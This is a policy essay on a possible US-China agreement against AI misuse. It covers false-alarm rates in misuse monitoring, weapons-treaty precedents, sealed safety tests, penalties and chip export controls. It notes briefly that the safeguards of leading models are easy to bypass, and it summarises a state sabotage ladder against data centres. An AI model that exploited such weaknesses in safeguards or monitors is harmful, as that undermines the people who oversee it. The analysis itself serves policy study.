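Even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare enough. Suppose that a service has B malicious users and G ordinary ones. The monitor flags a share s of the malicious users, and wrongly flags a share f of the ordinary ones. Then:

share of flags that are real = sB ÷ (sB + fG)

If 1,000 of a service's 1 billion users are malicious, a monitor with a 95 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate will flag 950 malicious users and about 1 million ordinary ones. Only about one flag in 1,050 will be correct. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many users of a real service are planning an attack, but the table shows which improvements help most.

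| Change | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 999,999 | 1 in 1,050 |
| The monitor detects every malicious user | 1,000 | 999,999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.001 percent | 950 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| The same attackers are among only 1 million users | 950 | 999 | About 1 in 2 |

Reducing false alarms changes the result far more than improving detection, which has little effect. The last row supports tiered access, because if only a million people can use a model's most dangerous functions and the company monitors those functions separately, each flag is much stronger evidence of misuse.

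A large company could review all the flags in the original example. At five minutes each, this would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 42 people. Sending the flags to another government would be much worse. An American company that shared every flag with Beijing would hand over details of a million innocent people to identify 950 suspects. Many of those people would probably be virologists and security engineers, whose names would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

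Having people review flags before sharing them would help, but many of the shared flags could still be false. If reviewers kept 90 percent of the real flags and 0.1 percent of the false ones, they would pass on 855 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones. In practice they would probably make more mistakes, because whatever made a virologist's work look suspicious to the software may also look suspicious to a person. A shared flag is therefore enough reason to investigate someone, but not to arrest them.

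These numbers strengthen the case for sharing attack patterns without users' names. Companies would identify a user only after a review found specific evidence, and the receiving government would promise to use the information only to stop the attack.

A country that reports ten times as many flags as another may have more attackers, or its filter may raise more false alarms. Governments could judge each other's monitoring better by testing it with decoy requests than by counting reports.

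### The biological and chemical precedents

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a misuse agreement, and it has no inspectors. In the early 1990s the United States, Britain and Russia visited one another's biological sites, but the visits ended in disputes over access. Members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

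The United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Supporters replied that even imperfect site visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the group did not resume negotiations.

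The Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to verify compliance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated this criticism in a message to a working group in Geneva on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, and said the convention has no permanent body to assess new science. A new body would also need resources, since Chan and colleagues note that international committees trying to prevent the misuse of biotechnology have been underfunded and had weak enforcement.

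Chemical weapons inspection has worked much better. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. They also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle listed substances.

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological weapons, largely because an army needs tonnes of them, and inspectors can measure tanks and compare them with records. A biological weapons programme can start from a vial and grow more when needed, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Limits on AI training resemble limits on chemical weapons because both involve large quantities that inspectors can count. An agreement against AI misuse is more like a ban on biological weapons, because the forbidden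 activity is small in scale and looks like legitimate work.

The comparison is not entirely discouraging. A hosted AI model can produce a signed record of what it did, which a fermentation tank can't.

Chemical inspection also has limits that would matter for AI. It is designed mainly to check governments, and it can't reliably find a small group making a few kilograms of a chemical weapon. Even governments can hide things from it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but declared only part of its weapons programme. Members can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any suspicious site, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A member that demands one has to accuse another publicly, and is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement would do better to make most inspections routine or random.

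### Inspecting without exposing secrets

The objection that defeated the biological protocol would be even stronger for AI, because a thief can copy a company's most valuable property in a single file. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say that an ideal system would let one country confirm that another is following the rules without exposing either country's most important secrets.

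Chemical inspectors have found some practical compromises between access and confidentiality. A country can cover sensitive displays, put away papers and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. Inspectors can also set their chemical analysers to report only substances relevant to the treaty, so that they don't learn a company's other formulas. A sealed AI test that releases only a pass or fail follows the same principle.

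Such a test protects the model better than the questions. A developer that sees the questions can train the model to refuse those and little else. In biology, a good set of questions is also dangerous in itself because it shows which steps experts think an attacker would find hardest. Questions from a government laboratory might reveal what that government knows about weapons.

Testers could use harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous subjects, although the results would be weaker evidence of whether the safeguards work. They could also keep the questions secret and replace them often. But if the US government alone writes the questions, the Chinese government can't tell whether American models are passing a difficult test or an easy one.

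Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of verification and keeping others confidential. For a misuse agreement, the two governments could publish the test's subjects, its scoring method and a set of harmless examples. Each would write half of the secret questions, and a model would have to pass both halves inside sealed hardware that neither side controlled alone. Neither government would see the other's questions or be able to make the whole test easy for its own companies. This would require hardware that both governments trusted, which they didn't have in December 2026.

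## Enforcement and states that stay outside

If inspections or outside tests reveal that a country's safeguards have failed, other governments need a way to get the safeguards fixed. The harshest penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies or sabotaging data centres, are better suited to a rival's bid for dominance than to a company's carelessness. For most failures, a private warning, a deadline and technical help would probably work better. Member governments would also have to persuade other countries to join, and would need protection from the models of those that don't.

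### The weakest developer

Suppose that ten developers have models good enough to help an attacker. Each keeps adequate safeguards with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

An attacker needs only one of the ten developers to fail, and the chance that at least one does is 40 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all ten succeed, each would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent.

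The independence assumption leaves out the links between failures. If any flaw that defeated one set of safeguards defeated all ten, the chance that all ten hold would be 95 percent, but a failure would open every model to misuse at once. If no two developers failed at the same time, the chance would be 50 percent. Real developers are probably somewhere in between. They copy one another's methods, and a company that weakens its safeguards to win customers pressures its competitors to do the same.

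The calculation also treats all developers as equally careful. If one of the ten has only a 50 percent chance of keeping adequate safeguards, the chance that all ten keep them falls to 32 percent. Improving the other nine from 95 to 99 percent raises it to 46 percent, while improving the weakest to 95 percent raises it to 60 percent. Governments should therefore concentrate on the least careful developer whose model is still useful to attackers.

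### What each penalty would do

In the earlier two-state example, cheating paid when the competitive gain g was more than 4. If a cheat suffers a penalty s with probability d, cheating pays only when:

g > 4 + ds

A penalty of 10 raises the limit to 7 if the chance of detection is 30 percent, but only to 4.1 if the chance is 1 percent. The entries below are judgements about the main options.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Speed | Cost to those imposing it | Main side effect |
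|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publicity** | Any government, tester or company | Days | Low | Attackers learn which model to use |
| **Suspension of shared information** | Any member that supplies it | Days | Low at first | Both sides may miss an attack |
| **Loss of access to models** | Countries with leading closed models | Hours or days | Lost sales | Defenders lose useful tools |
| **Loss of access to chips** | The United States and a few allies | Months or years | Lost sales and the expense of catching smugglers | The target builds its own chip industry |
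| **Sanctions** | Large economies or the UN Security Council | Weeks or months | Lost trade | Uninvolved people and firms suffer |
| **Sabotage** | States with strong cyber or military forces | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation | A wider conflict |

Publicizing a fault is the easiest enforcement measure to use, once the developer has had time to repair it. Ending information sharing with a careless country could make its safeguards worse, so members should keep sending it emergency warnings.

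The United States can already withdraw access to models quickly. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) describes American export controls as a de facto licensing system that determines who may use which models. But China had little access to the best American models by late 2026, so it had little to lose from being cut off. Such bans also have gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) notes that customers in China could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI had nominally barred them.

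A ban also needs a clear standard. Dodge and Hochberg point out that people can bypass the safeguards of every leading model fairly easily, so no model could pass a test that allowed no bypasses.

Chip restrictions work slowly because a country can keep using the chips it already has. Belfield would let members reconsider a ban once a country complied. A government could also stop a single company from assembling a large cluster of chips, which would be fairer than punishing the whole country for the company's failure.

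Sanctions can do serious economic damage without changing a government's policy. The Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea has carried out five more tests since. The United States and China could each veto UN sanctions against themselves.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal for deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state trying to dominate its rivals with AI endangers them whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so the rivals would rather disable the project than wait. If every state expects its rivals to do this, none has much reason to seek dominance. They describe the leading AI powers as already being in this position, without a treaty.

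Its ladder of possible actions has five steps:

1. spying on developers
2. covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. They think a state couldn't escape the threat by putting its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers and disloyal employees could still cause damage.

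Some writers think a voluntary halt to AI development would fail without a threat of force, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. That argument doesn't apply to a rule against AI helping terrorists, since no army needs terrorists to have that help.

Sabotage is also badly suited to preventing misuse. Much misuse happens on ordinary commercial services, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states can avoid attacking data centres that only run such services. Attacking a data centre also wouldn't remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Covert sabotage works poorly as a penalty because a developer that believes its training run failed by accident has no reason to improve its safeguards.

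### Penalties for carelessness

A safeguard may fail because of a software bug, a careless company, a weak regulator or a secret decision to help an attacker, and other governments often can't tell which. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking unenforceable. The pledge depended on a government's "intent", and neither side trusted the other to judge it. An AI agreement would be easier to enforce if its duties didn't depend on intent. Members could instead check whether a developer ran the agreed tests, reported a failure promptly and fixed it by a deadline.

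Harsh penalties can also encourage governments to hide failures. Suppose that a government discovers a failure at one of its companies. It suffers a penalty r if it reports the failure. If it hides the failure, others find out with probability q and impose a penalty h. Reporting is cheaper when:

r < qh

If others would discover a hidden failure 20 percent of the time, then to make reporting worthwhile, the penalty for hiding it must be more than five times the penalty for reporting it. The simplest solution is to make the penalty for reporting close to zero. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA.

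After a developer's first failure, members could privately notify its government, set a deadline and offer technical help. If the developer missed the deadline, members could publish a general warning and stop their cloud companies from hosting the model. They could then restrict the developer's chips or foreign sales. Penalties against the whole country would make sense only if its government had protected the developer or concealed the failure.

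This sequence works less well for open-weight models, because a repair doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. Members would have to penalise a company for publishing a model without the agreed tests, and the penalty could only discourage future untested releases.

### Chip controls after November 2026

The United States has required licences to export certain advanced chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay the US government 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, but Nvidia's most advanced chips remained banned.

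In November 2026 the department tightened the rules. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which avoided restrictions on physical shipments. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the change, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the details:

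- **Data centres serving Chinese companies.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.
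- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers.
- **Model weights.** The rule abolishes an export category for weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

The new rule may slow the training of Chinese models, but it does almost nothing to stop people from misusing models that Chinese companies have already published, because an attacker needs far fewer than 760 chips.

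Enforcement of the earlier rules was slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, Bessent complained that the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Penalties are less likely to deter violations if officials postpone them to protect diplomatic relations.

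### Whether to bargain with chips

Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander also want chips kept out of the safety talks. A Bloomberg column republished by Jewish World Review argues that the talks should be protected from the two countries' wider economic rivalry. It cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A chip deal would also be uneven, because China could stop enforcing safeguards at any time, while the United States couldn't take back chips it had sold.

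Either side can still be angry about chips when they are off the agenda. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that some experts think tighter controls could antagonise China and endanger the dialogue. MacCarthy (2026) predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Washington would tighten controls but the talks would survive. So far this has been correct. The new rule took effect on the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent still announced an understanding on military AI afterwards. This was a mild test, though, because data centres serving Chinese companies still had 90 days to get their licences.

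Chip access can encourage good safeguards only if it depends on them. If a country will be denied chips, or allowed to buy them, whether or not it keeps an agreement, chip access gives it no reason to comply. The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to China and has approved sales of the H200, but neither policy depends on Chinese safeguards.

Analysts disagree about how much China wants American chips. McGuire notes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. MacCarthy thinks the Chinese government would rather accept a temporary gap than depend on the United States, and that it is promoting domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Both could be right, since companies need chips now and the government is planning for later years. In that case, American leverage will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

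### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to sign and cheat. They say the law would force American companies to obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed them. They also argue that China would benefit from any slowdown because it is behind.

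Dodge and Hochberg compare cheating on an AI agreement to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They add that a state that cheats can learn about a compliant state's technology through the treaty. They also think AI is nearly impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

The risk that China would sign and not comply is a strong argument against limits on capability, but a weaker one against a misuse agreement. Leading American developers already test their models and monitor users, so if China did nothing, the United States would mainly lose what it spent on some extra checks and reports.

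The history of arms control is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, more than twice as many as the United States. But inspectors could count missiles, so the treaty is better evidence for agreements that are easy to check.

Their point about learning is harder to answer, but sharing methods without findings, as Knight and Singer propose, would reduce the danger. Each country could also reserve the right to suspend its duties if the other stopped meeting its own, as treaty law generally allows after a serious breach.

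Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chipmaking equipment, software and cloud services. They cite estimates that the American and allied advantage will last five to ten years, but admit that enforcement has been poor. For example, a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. The November rule is meant to prevent this, though it has little effect on misuse.

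### American opposition to global rules

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

His position still allows an agreement that each government enforces through its own laws. The main disadvantage is that the United States could then punish other countries' companies while deciding for itself whether American ones had complied. Smaller members would have little recourse if an American model helped an attacker.

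Other countries can influence American companies without the US government's agreement. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. A small country acting alone would have less influence, because a company might leave its market rather than comply.

A future president might be more willing to accept international rules, but keeping the United States committed to them would still be difficult. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement without that vote, but a successor can usually abandon it just as easily.

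### Poorer countries and exclusion

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty call it unfair because it divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. Belfield concedes that his proposed chip agreement could attract the same criticism.

The November rule shows why poorer countries might worry. An American-owned data centre in Brazil can qualify for an exemption from the new licence requirement, but a Brazilian-owned one can't, even if its owner has never broken a rule. The US government's stated reason is the risk that chips will end up in countries such as China.

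Excluding these countries could also make everyone less safe. Qi Haotian notes that many developing countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and lack the capacity to respond. Small groups there could use AI to cause disruption that spreads across borders. Zheng Lefeng wants governments to focus on preventing the most catastrophic uses of AI instead of broadly denying countries the technology.

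But generous help could spread dangerous capabilities. Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement should therefore favour help that is hard to turn into a weapon.

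### Reasons to join

Monitored access to closed models fits that description fairly well. A member's health ministry, for example, could have an advanced model scan hospital software for flaws. But the order against Anthropic's models in June gave foreign governments reason to doubt that such access would last. The supplying country could promise to give notice before cutting off a member and to exempt hospitals and other critical services from the cutoff.

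Help with cyber defence may be even more attractive, since a country doesn't need an AI industry to benefit from it. Richer members could pay for software repairs, send early warnings of new flaws and help restore systems after an attack. These members would benefit too, because criminals often use poorly protected computers in one country to attack another.

Many governments would also need help with regulation. Members could give them model laws, train their officials and lend them testers. Several small countries could share a testing team, since few of them have enough developers to keep one busy.

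China would gain less from this because it has its own models and experts, but it might still value the proposed reports on software flaws. Its companies could also benefit if members accepted one another's safety tests, as in the certification scheme described earlier, because approval in China would then help them sell abroad.

These benefits give members something to lose if they break the rules. A government that repeatedly ignored failures could first lose access to the newest models. Members should be slower to withdraw help with defence, because doing so would punish patients and bank customers for their government's decisions.

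### If a country never joins

A country with no leading developer and few data centres could stay outside an agreement without doing much harm, unless criminals began to operate from it. A country that rents out a lot of computing power matters more, because attackers could run models there. Members could pressure its cloud companies, which need foreign chips and customers.

The most serious gap would be a country whose developers publish highly capable models. Suppose that the ten developers in the first example all reach 99.5 percent, but an eleventh, outside the agreement, has only an even chance of keeping adequate safeguards. The chance that all eleven do so is:

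0.995¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 48 percent

A state outside the agreement does less damage by publishing a model if that model is well behind the others, because attackers still can't get the newest capabilities from it. Member states could test each model the outsider published and warn defenders about what it could do. They could also forbid their own cloud companies to host it without safeguards, although people could still run it privately. DNA screening and software patches would still protect members.

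An agreement could begin without most countries, but it would need both the United States and China to be fully effective. If China stayed out, members could still restrict the best closed models. That would delay attackers by only about four to seven months, based on 2026 estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking.
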